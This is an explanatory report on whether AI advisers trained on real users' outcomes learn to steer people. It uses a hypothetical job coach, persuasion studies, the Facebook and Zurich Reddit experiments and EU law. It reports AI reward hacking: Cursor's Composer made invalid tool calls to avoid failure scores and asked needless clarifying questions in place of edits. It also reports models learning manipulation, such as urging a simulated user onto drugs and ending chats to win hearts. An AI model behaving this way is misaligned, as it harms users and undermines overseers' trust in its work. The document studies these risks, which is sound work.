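An auditor who suspects the coach of steering users also has to work out which messages caused the outcome. Transcripts alone may show a steady habit of discouragement, but not its effect on people's lives. Ten mild nudges that each look like ordinary advice are harder to spot. To measure the effect of one nudge, the auditor would need 9,800 easily led users per group, the same number as the training process, and would have to know which users were easily led.

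Transcripts alone may not show whether pushing helped or harmed. Suppose the coach can see users' calendars, but the company's logs leave them out. It pushes only the half of users with no interviews booked, and everyone ends up in suitable work. Perhaps the pushed users would otherwise have failed and pushing would have made no difference to the rest, so its average effect is +50 percentage points. Or perhaps the pushed users would have succeeded anyway and pushing would have prevented the others from finding suitable work, so its average effect is −50. Zhang uses a similar construction to prove that text, actions and outcomes could be insufficient to determine even the direction of an effect. The training process avoids this problem when the coach's choices are partly random and training uses everything the coach saw.

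Auditors could ask the company to randomise some messages. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, analysed HeartSteps, a study that did this with prompts to take a short walk or stretch. For six weeks, an app decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to send each of 37 people a prompt. Sending one prompt during the first five weeks raised average daily steps in the sixth by an estimated 69, with a 95% range from −107 to 245. The estimate for a prompt at the start of the study was larger, at 344 steps, but its range also included zero. Although the app randomised prompts at about 6,500 possible moments, 37 people were too few to detect the lasting effect of a typical prompt.

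A model's reasoning could help narrow down which message caused the outcome, but companies often show only summaries of it. Bansal and colleagues examined 91 decisions in which two OpenAI models had recorded in their notes why they were holding back on stock. The reasoning summaries explained none of these decisions. DeepSeek's model, whose full reasoning was available, gave the explanation in 43 of 45 cases.

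## Limited experimentation on real people

A company has to send a message to find out what it does to someone. With simulated users, it can send anything, then go back and send the same user something else. A real job seeker goes through her search only once, and a bad message could harm her. These limits make it harder for training to discover steering that works. How much harder depends mostly on how often the model steers people before training starts.

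### What only a simulator allows

Williams and colleagues tested a trained therapy model on two versions of a simulated man, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who was tempted to take a little to get through his shifts. The versions differed only in two lines about his character. The model told him to take the drug when he was described as dependent on the chatbot, but planned to warn him about relapse when he was described as open to other ways of handling stress.

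Replaying a person like this removes chance from the comparison. Of 100 easily led job seekers, suppose 50 would say yes to the survey whatever the coach did, 20 would say yes only if the coach pushed them, and 30 would say no either way. If a simulator could replay each person with everything except the pushing held fixed, one changed answer would prove that pushing had an effect. Replaying just 14 people would give a 96% chance of finding one. Without replay, the company needs 98 easily led people in each group, because it sees only one answer from each person.

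Developers can also safely try extreme responses in a simulator. Suh and colleagues say one advantage of simulation is that nobody has to deal with an undertrained model. A developer can test praise for theft on a simulated patient thousands of times, but a clinic couldn't knowingly try this on even one real patient. Only the cost of computing limits the number of trials, so a developer can run millions.

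### Limits on live training

Developers can restrict a model that learns from real users by keeping each update small, penalising drift from the starting model and blocking some responses.

Limiting the size of each update slows the spread of steering but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each update can raise the odds of steering by at most 20%. A model that steers 0.1% of easily led users could still be steering half of them after 38 updates. That would take 19 years at two updates a year, but eight days at one update every five hours. Williams and colleagues reduced the size of their updates by 10% after every round, and harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

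A drift penalty keeps steering rare for as long as the penalty outweighs the reward, but it never brings the rate to zero. Monitoring the average drift may not reveal the problem. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the old one to give each response. If steering of easily led users rises from 0.1% to 96%, the divergence for those users is about 6.5, but if they are 2% of users, the average over everyone is 0.13. A harmless change, such as opening 75% of conversations with a greeting instead of 50%, would produce about the same average.

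Blocking can eliminate a kind of steering, but only if the filter detects it. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings, the model learned to discourage users from booking. A company could go further and let the coach send only messages that staff had approved, which would rule out invented claims about second offers. The coach could still choose which true messages to send and when, for example by leaving the retraining course until last.

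### Finding steering by chance

Suppose the starting model steers in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and steering pays off only with the 2% of users who are easily led. To keep things simple, each conversation has its own recorded outcome. The expected number of useful examples in a million conversations is:

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02 = 0.2

There is an 82% chance that the million conversations contain no useful example. If the model initially steers in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the million contain 20 useful examples on average.

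Training needs more than one example to distinguish a trick that works from a lucky result. The earlier formula required 98 easily led users in each group. Here the model leaves almost everyone alone. Luck barely affects the average for this much larger group of unsteered users, so about 49 steered users are enough.

| Starting rate of steering | Useful examples per million conversations | Conversations needed for 49 examples |
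|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 245 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 24.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2.45 million |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 245,000 |

The job coach's company, with 10,000 users every six months and one conversation each, would take 50 years to reach a million conversations. A large chatbot might have 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) assume for illustration in *Who's in Charge?*. It would reach a million in about 14 minutes, and even at the lowest rate in the table it would produce 20 useful examples a day. Limited experimentation therefore protects the users of a small service much better than those of a large one, if the large one can find out how its users' lives turned out.

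The starting rate also affects how quickly steering spreads once it has appeared in training. While steering is rare, training changes its log-odds by an average amount proportional to its current rate, so a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 takes 100 times as long to double its rate as one that starts at 1 in 1,000. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes about half of the time until steering becomes common. An auditor could see almost no change for years and then a rapid rise.

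Developers can encourage a model to experiment by making its word choice more random or by rewarding unusual responses. If this doubled the amount of steering, the expected number of useful examples would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4. Much of the extra randomness would also produce nonsense, and steering requires coherent sentences that suit the person. A starting model that had learned pushy sales talk from its training text could easily steer 100 times as often as a more careful one. The starting model's habits therefore matter more than deliberate experimentation, and banning experiments does little to make a pushy model safe.

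Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence about how a model behaves in use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using another Claude model to rate them. In 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300, the assistant had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a million conversations would include 760 such cases. If 2% of users were easily led and they were no more likely than others to be involved, about 15 of those cases would involve an easily led user.

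The study rated the potential for harm, and the assistant was mostly agreeing with beliefs that users already held, so these cases aren't the same as steering. But two of the study's findings suggest that 15 could be too low for a job coach. Conversations with more vulnerable users had higher rates of moderate or severe potential for harm, so multiplying the two percentages underestimates the overlap. The rate also varied by subject and was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

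### How mild habits grow

The calculation seems to conflict with the results of the simulated experiments. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model and relied only on random sampling, yet harmful strategies appeared within a few rounds of a few thousand conversations each. If the model had initially praised theft in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, 20,000 conversations would have contained 0.2 examples on average.

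The model could probably reach the extreme behaviour gradually. Williams and colleagues suggest that their training method was good at picking up small changes in harmless replies that raised the rating. A slightly more approving reply scored a little better, so the next model was more approving on average, and its most approving replies went further still. Some settings also required less change, because the starting model already agreed with users a good deal about politics and sometimes gave harmful advice about risky actions.

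Suppose the job coach starts out mildly discouraging in 1 of every 100 conversations, and this raises an easily led user's chance of a yes by 5 percentage points instead of 20. A million conversations would contain 200 useful examples, about a quarter of the 784 that training needs for this smaller effect. The strong version, at 1 in 100,000 conversations, would supply 0.2 useful examples, or 0.4% of the 49 that training needs. By this measure, the mild habit is about 60 times easier to learn, and it can lead to the strong one.

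This gradual route should be slower with real outcomes, because the job survey records only yes or no, while the simulated ratings could register a tiny improvement in a single reply. But the route also weakens a common reason for reassurance, that a safety-trained model almost never does anything extreme.

Safety training may have made exploration harder where the danger was obvious. Williams and colleagues think that notes calling users gullible may have made the model more careful with them, which would explain why it learned faster when users were identified by a favourite colour instead. A company's records about its users are unlikely to include such a clear warning.

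### Learning from recorded behaviour

A model can also learn from experiments that other people have already run. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used only recordings of people playing together to train agents to influence people. The game was a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup.

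The team recorded 20 games under the ordinary rules. In 5 more, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other player didn't know about it. The team then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. The team could rescore the old recordings under the new rules because the score depends only on what happens in the game.

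The training method estimates the long-term value of each action and lowers its estimate for actions missing from the recordings. It can still combine pieces of different games. In some recordings a player put a plate down on a counter, and in others a player picked up a nearby plate. The trained agent put a plate next to its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup. The team checked the recordings and found no example of this strategy.

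Ten people then played with the agents, for 30 games per kitchen and method. The trained agent scored higher than both the agents that imitated the recordings and one that had practised in a simulator. In a second experiment, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy. It blocked the way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work. To check whether influence explained the higher scores, the team paired the agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, and all the methods scored about the same.

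The study shows that an AI system can learn to influence people without live trial and error or an example of the finished strategy. It is much weaker evidence about conversation, because a player has only six possible actions at each step and sees the result within the game. A coach can choose from a vast number of sentences, and its company can't rescore an old conversation to learn what different advice would have achieved. Hong, Levine and Dragan call their game substantially simpler than real applications and suggest dialogue as a subject for further work.

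The charity-appeal study described earlier continued that work with 1,017 recorded conversations. Hong and colleagues explain that an agent can learn from a fixed set of records only if they contain at least traces of good strategies, which are rare when most people persuade badly, so they added replies invented in hindsight. An agent that only imitated the most successful quarter of the recordings raised $0.31 per conversation, just over half as much as the full method, though the study was too small to measure the gap precisely.

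Their final policy shows how the records shape what the agent does:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × e^(α(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

- π₀(a | s) is the probability that a model trained on the dialogues chooses word a after the conversation so far, s.
- Q(s, a) − V(s) compares the reward expected after that word with the best reward expected from that point in the conversation. It is about zero for the best word and negative for worse ones.
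- α controls how strongly this difference changes the choice.

A word with zero probability under π₀ still has zero probability after training, however valuable it might be. Exploration therefore comes from the habits already in the records. If a job coach learned from the files of recruiters who pushed 5% of their clients, a million conversations would contain about 1,000 useful examples, even though nobody had run an experiment.

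*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary chatbots. It trained models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, using each user's next message as the signal. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in these conversations, so the new models learned from how people had responded to other models. Their scores rose on tests of instruction-following. Training on randomly chosen conversations slightly lowered maths and coding scores.

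In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 1,600 recorded conversations between pharmacists and patients to teach a model which questions to ask and when to stop. At each point in a conversation, another language model listed what the pharmacist later found out. A question scored 1 if it targeted something on that list, 0.5 if it was only relevant and 0 otherwise, and the score counted only if the model was right to continue. Alibaba then put the model into live use in a large medical service, where, by the company's own assessment, it outperformed human experts.

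The reward in that study depended on what pharmacists had asked, not on whether patients recovered. The model therefore had little chance to discover a form of steering that the pharmacists never used, but it could learn any that shaped their questions. If human job advisers had asked anxious clients about their rent to hurry them, an AI coach trained this way would learn to ask about rent too.

### Practising on simulated users first

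A model can't test its own variations on fixed records, so developers have a reason to add live training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained on recorded conversations and predicts "major gains" from a deployed model that keeps learning from its users. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a sales agent on past customer conversations, then refining it during live use with continual compliance checks. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that simulations can't cover everything a deployed model will encounter, even as they become more faithful.

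A company could do the early training with simulated users instead and then adjust the model on real outcomes. The limits on live experimentation would matter much less, because the model would already have explored in simulation. If simulated training raised the coach's rate of steering from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the first million real conversations would contain 200 useful examples instead of 0.2.

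The drift penalty could also stop helping. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of steering an easily led user by about 7.4. Steering stays below 0.01% if drift is measured from the original model. If the company uses the simulator-trained model as its new starting point, the same penalty allows about 7%. The company could avoid this by continuing to measure drift from the original model, but the penalty would then also penalise the useful things the coach had learned in simulation.

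Tactics learned in simulation may fail with people. Suh and colleagues point out that role-played users respond almost the same way each time, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. If a tactic makes real people less likely to say yes, live training should gradually remove it. But live training would keep any tactics that worked, and simulation only has to make the coach try enough of them.

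A more realistic simulator makes this more likely. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with their realistic simulator also did well with role-playing simulators it hadn't trained with, but assistants trained with role-playing simulators didn't do well with the realistic one. They suggest testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators as a cheap substitute for testing with people. A company could use the same test to look for pressure tactics that work on several kinds of simulated user before the coach talks to real people.

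Simulated practice can also make steering rarer. If simulated customers learn how a purchase turned out before they rate the chatbot, training discourages false promises, so the chatbot makes fewer of them when the live stage starts. No published experiment appears to have tracked a model's steering through both stages, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### What an auditor can't observe

Suppose live training has finished and the coach now pushes every easily led user. The auditor sees that 70% of them answer yes on the survey. Of every 100, 20 would have answered no under neutral advice, but nothing in their records distinguishes them from the 50 who would have answered yes anyway. Other users aren't a fair comparison, because they lack the trait that made the coach push. Earlier users aren't a fair comparison either if the job market has changed.

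Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic had released two new models around that time, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were responsible. The people giving feedback might have changed, or users might have come to trust the assistant more.

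Looking for regret in the transcripts can miss actual harm. The study could detect such harm only when users revealed it in the same conversation, so its rates are probably lower bounds. Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs still held them.

Training needed to compare pushed users with others only while the coach was learning. Once the coach pushes everyone who is easily led, it can continue without that comparison, but an auditor who arrives then has no easily led users who weren't pushed to compare them with. The company would have to randomly assign some users to neutral advice from the start. That would take the same 4,900 people in each group as before, even if the auditor could recognise the easily led users. The company can't create that group afterwards from the same people, because they have already had the coach's advice.

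## Ethics review and the rules on testing people

A study that gives some job seekers neutral advice and others a coach that may learn to steer them is an experiment on people, so a university would need an ethics board's approval before running it. A US company that trained the same coach on the same users only to improve its product usually wouldn't need anyone's approval. An ethics board can therefore block a study of steering while a company goes ahead with the training that might cause it.

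### What a board examines

Ethics boards in the US work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which covers approval, informed consent and suspending a study (*Electronic Code of Federal Regulations*). Researchers must keep risks as low as a sound design allows, and the benefits and expected knowledge must justify the risks that remain. Participants must normally know what the study involves and agree to it. A board can waive or alter consent only under strict conditions, including that the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable otherwise.

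The rule requires extra safeguards for people who are easy to pressure, and its examples include people at an economic disadvantage, as many job seekers are. Researchers must also monitor the data for signs of harm where appropriate, and the board can stop a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

Recent persuasion studies show how researchers work within such limits. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that received people's heart-rate and pupil data. Under the approved protocol, the researchers could hide this only during the first two conversations and had to explain it at the end. People discussed everyday opinions, not their health, money or safety, and could stop at any time. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked about a fictional situation with an assistant that had a hidden incentive. The consent form told them they would learn some details only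 afterwards.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) took a larger risk in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, they instructed language models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially, but later corrections reversed the increase. Training on delayed outcomes is much harder to approve than a short study of opinions, because a correction can't bring back a job offer that someone turned down six months earlier.

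### Which tests need approval

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, according to the University of North Carolina's glossary entry *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*. Research involves human subjects if the investigator obtains information by interacting with living people or uses private information that identifies them.

The job coach's users clearly fit the second part. Whether the six months of training count as research depends on why the company does it. The training would count if it were designed to find out whether models trained on outcomes learn to manipulate people, but probably not if it were designed only to raise the coach's success rate.

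Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* lists four kinds of activity that the regulation specifically excludes: certain journalism and scholarship, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and national security work. Product testing isn't on the list, so whether the rule covers it depends on the general definition of research and on who funds the work. The rule applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, so it generally doesn't cover research that a private company funds itself, although a university partner may have its own review requirements.

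Medical products can fall under separate rules. According to Marshall University, the Food and Drug Administration has its own definition of research, based on experiments with a "test article", such as a drug or device. A private company's chatbot for quitting smoking could therefore need review if it counted as a medical device, while its job-coaching chatbot wouldn't.

This difference has shaped the evidence on steering. Williams et al. and Liang et al. used simulations partly because of ethical concerns. Yet Williams et al. note that companies already retrain models on feedback from real users. Meta and Cursor have both done so.

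Academics can still study AI influence on a large scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations with real people to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's opinion. Using the model to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies made open-weight chatbots 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. Across the study, methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. But the researchers measured opinions straight after a short conversation, and they had told the chatbots to persuade. The result doesn't show whether a chatbot rewarded for a later outcome would start manipulating people without being told to persuade them.

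In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested covert influence over a longer period, randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three conditions. In one, a chatbot argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

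This is some evidence that covert steering is less effective with real people than it is in simulations. However, an average of 1 point could mean that 5% of people moved by 20 points and nobody else moved. Kalla's chatbot was also following an instruction, so it could not learn from rewards which approach worked.

### One proposal through review

Suppose the job coach's company and a university propose a training study with 10,000 job seekers in each six-month round. They will reward the coach for every user who reports suitable work and want to find out whether it learns to push people. The board asks for five changes. The table uses invented figures, except for the original payoff of 0.20 from earlier sections.

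| Change | Payoff from pushing an easily led user during the study | Payoff if the company keeps training after launch |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The job must match the user's original goals | −0.03 | −0.03 if the company keeps this measure |
| Staff block false claims | 0.05 | 0.20 if the checks end |
| Users get a warning about the coach's incentive | Possibly lower | Back to 0.20 if the warnings end |
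| Researchers screen out easily led people | 0.20, but with far fewer people | 0.20 |
| The study stops at the first clear case of pressure | 0.20 until it stops | 0.20 |

The first change removes the incentive for this kind of pushing, because after six months 45% of pushed users have a job that matches the occupation and pay they named at the start, compared with 48% of users who weren't pushed. Researchers would have to record these goals before the first conversation, or the coach could get a higher reward by persuading people to aim lower. Other forms of steering might still be rewarded, but this one would not be as long as the company kept the new survey.

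Blocking false claims leaves the coach with milder tactics, such as mentioning the man's rent whenever he hesitates, which add only 5 percentage points. Blocking lowers the reward from manipulation only while staff are checking messages. If the company ends the checks at launch and keeps training, the coach can learn that false claims are rewarded more.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered experiment with people in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence. *Just the Facts* (2026) found no clear reduction when researchers told people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. The estimated effect was 1.8 points smaller with the warning, but the 95% range was from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. In that study, factual arguments produced much of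 the change in belief. Warnings may work better against pressure without good arguments behind it. Neither study tested warnings over months of advice.

Screening out easily led people protects them but makes manipulation harder to detect. If screening removes 90% of easily led people and 10% of everyone else, 8,840 of 10,000 applicants remain, and only 20 of them are easily led. Pushing one of these 20 still earns an extra 0.20 on average, but the study would need about ten rounds, or five years, to include as many easily led people as one round without screening.

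After launch, the company stops screening, so each round again includes 200 easily led users. If the company has also stopped training the coach, the coach won't learn to push these users, although they may respond badly to a mild habit that didn't affect the people in the study. If training continues, the coach has its first good opportunity to learn to push them. The company might not be looking for pushing, because the study would have found little or none.

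The board may not consider this its concern. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge from a study as research risks. The rule's example is an effect on public policy, so a board could still ask what will happen to the trained coach. But a board that reads its responsibility narrowly would leave harm to later customers out of its decision.

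The stopping rule also has to detect pushing. Reading transcripts for pressure could do this, but watching for a fall in the six-month success rate would not, because pushing raises that rate. Stopping at the first clear case would protect the remaining participants, but the researchers wouldn't learn whether training would have made that behaviour more common.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

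In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for a week. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For some people, the company left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words, and for others a share of those containing negative words. For control groups, it left out a similar share of posts at random.

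People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, a drop of about 0.1%, and slightly more negative ones. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier, detecting an effect that small takes about 39,200 people per group. Facebook could run a study that large in a week, but a university study with a few thousand participants would probably miss the effect.

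Facebook hadn't asked these people to take part and relied on its general data policy as consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but acknowledged that the Common Rule hadn't applied to Facebook as a private company. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the experiment, and Facebook later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way.

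The experiment became controversial because the researchers published it. If Facebook had only used the result to adjust its feed, outsiders might never have heard of it. The effects were tiny and the experiment didn't train a language model, so it is weak evidence about how strongly an AI job coach could steer someone.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The later case involved language models directly. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted comments there without telling anyone that an AI had written them.

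The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports comments on 1,061 posts. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, and a language model chose the best. One version received only the post, while another also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A third used a GPT-4o model the team had trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

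| Source of comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

Training on real people's past reactions therefore didn't produce the most persuasive system. But the other two versions also used models from Anthropic and Meta, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The team excluded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If a comment affected whether the author deleted the post, the success rates could be misleading.

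In a Reddit experiment, a researcher checked every AI-generated comment for harmful or unethical content before it appeared. The AI accounts still posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Requiring staff to approve each of the job coach's messages could fail in the same way if staff didn't regard a persuasive falsehood as harmful.

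The team wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to the university's fuller account, reported by Swissinfo, the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. The university said the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

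After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it called the risks minimal and considered suppressing the results disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The researchers at first argued that the benefits far outweighed the risks, then apologised and decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

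Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected the idea that deceiving people without consent was low risk. The moderators contrasted the experiment with work by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were. That method didn't expose unsuspecting users to AI arguments, but it couldn't show whether those arguments would have changed anyone's mind on the forum.

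### The European ban on manipulative systems

The EU's AI Act applies to private companies whether or not they call their work research. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned two kinds of influence, which Paul, Weiss describe in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The first is the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the second is the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans apply only when the system materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

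The coach's false claim about second offers looks like a deceptive technique. Leaving the retraining course until last probably doesn't, because everything the coach says in that case is true. A regulator would still have to show that the false claim caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to, and a slightly worse job might not be enough. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could protect a man who can't pay his rent, but might not protect someone who is merely trusting.

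Lawyers disagree about the role of intent in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, which matters for a model that learns to manipulate during training. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidance as requiring that the company providing or using the system intend significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban can apply even when nobody intends to manipulate.

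The Act's wording favours the broader reading. The passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the Act's introduction says that intent to cause significant harm isn't necessary. Because of the word "purposefully", it is still arguable whether the Act covers a technique that nobody chose. The Commission's guidelines won't settle this because they aren't binding, as the law firm Wiggin notes.

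DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exceptions also apply to these bans. One exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company therefore can't avoid the bans by calling a live coach an experiment.

But Article 5 doesn't require an ethics board to approve the coach's training. A regulator would usually step in after harm had occurred or become likely, and would then have to work out what the coach had caused. EU law may not cover subtle steering at all. In 2026, the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* reported researchers' concern that EU law doesn't directly address the small ways AI writing tools can shift opinion.

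### Is a test worse than an untested change?

Defenders of product experiments point out that companies change their services all the time. They argue that if a company may give a new version to everyone, it shouldn't need special permission to give it to half of its users and measure the result.

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) report 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Participants often considered it inappropriate to compare two policies by assigning people to them at random, even when they accepted giving either policy to everyone without a test. One example compared two ways of reminding doctors about safety precautions. Meyer and colleagues worry that such objections discourage organisations from finding out which option works better.

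Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) dispute this interpretation for companies. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst option. People who objected to testing the job coach might therefore be objecting to pressure on job seekers rather than to the test itself.

The argument for testing is strong when the company will introduce outcome-based training anyway. Giving half of the users a fixed, neutral coach would expose about 100 easily led people to the new coach in each round instead of 200, and would give an auditor the necessary comparison group. One round could be enough to detect a 20-point effect, provided the company can identify these people and the new coach is already pushing them.

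But Meyer and colleagues asked about policies that people could judge in advance. A coach that keeps learning may start out harmless and become manipulative within a year, so accepting the first version doesn't mean accepting later ones. The company would need to review the coach after each update and be ready to stop the test, even if the success rate was rising.

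## What happened when models were trained on real people's responses

Several companies have trained models on the reactions of people using their products, and researchers have done similar work with volunteers. In the best-documented cases, the reward arrived within about an hour, and sometimes within seconds, so none of these models learned from what happened to someone weeks later. The cases are still useful evidence because the feedback came mostly from real people and was often sparse, noisy or incomplete.

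### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues used their reward model, which predicts hearts, to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Every version had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts varied.

During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt. The reward models scored the replies, so users took no part in this stage, and the team trained the model on those that scored best. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

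| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% range for that gain is about 19% to 37%, and the range for the moderate version is about 1% to 19%.

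People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average message. The aggressive version began ending conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The farewells probably explain little of the gain. Even if each one earned hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 percentage points probably came from a more cheerful and encouraging tone, the change the team noticed most when reading the replies. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

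A warmer tone can be a form of steering, although the results don't show that it harmed anyone. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the reward for hearts did little to favor true replies over pleasant but false ones, and any stronger incentive for accuracy had to come from the other rewards.

Han and colleagues found these changes by reading replies and running a program that classifies tone. They warn that this approach doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes. They broke down the gain in hearts by type of conversation, but didn't report whether lonely or distressed users ended up worse off. If the trained model had tripled the hearts in 2% of conversations and changed nothing elsewhere, total hearts would have risen by 4%, well within the test's margin of error of about 9 points either way.

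### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains it on users' reactions. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before releasing the next version. Feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, and the whole cycle can take as little as five hours. In live comparisons, this training increased how often Composer's edits stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

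Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making an invalid tool call when it was likely to fail at the task. It uses tools to do things like open a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Discarding an example doesn't reinforce it, but training made failures with valid calls less likely, so invalid calls could take their place.

With invented scores of +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for a discarded attempt, Composer would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 by honestly trying a task with a 30% chance of success. A broken call would score 0, which is better than the average for an honest attempt whenever failure is more likely than success. Cursor fixed the problem by scoring broken calls as failures.

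Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions would have been sensible, but the reward function never gave Composer less reward for asking too many questions than for editing. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor's staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

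Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking but makes it harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempt at cheating becomes "a bug report" that the company can use.

Neither of their examples provides much support for this. Cursor discarded broken tool calls before calculating rewards, so an annoyed user couldn't have lowered the reward for them. In the clarifying-question example, users' reactions evidently weren't enough to reverse the trend, and staff had to step in. Any one question could have seemed reasonable to the person who received it. The problem only became obvious in the overall editing rate, which a company could also track in a simulator.

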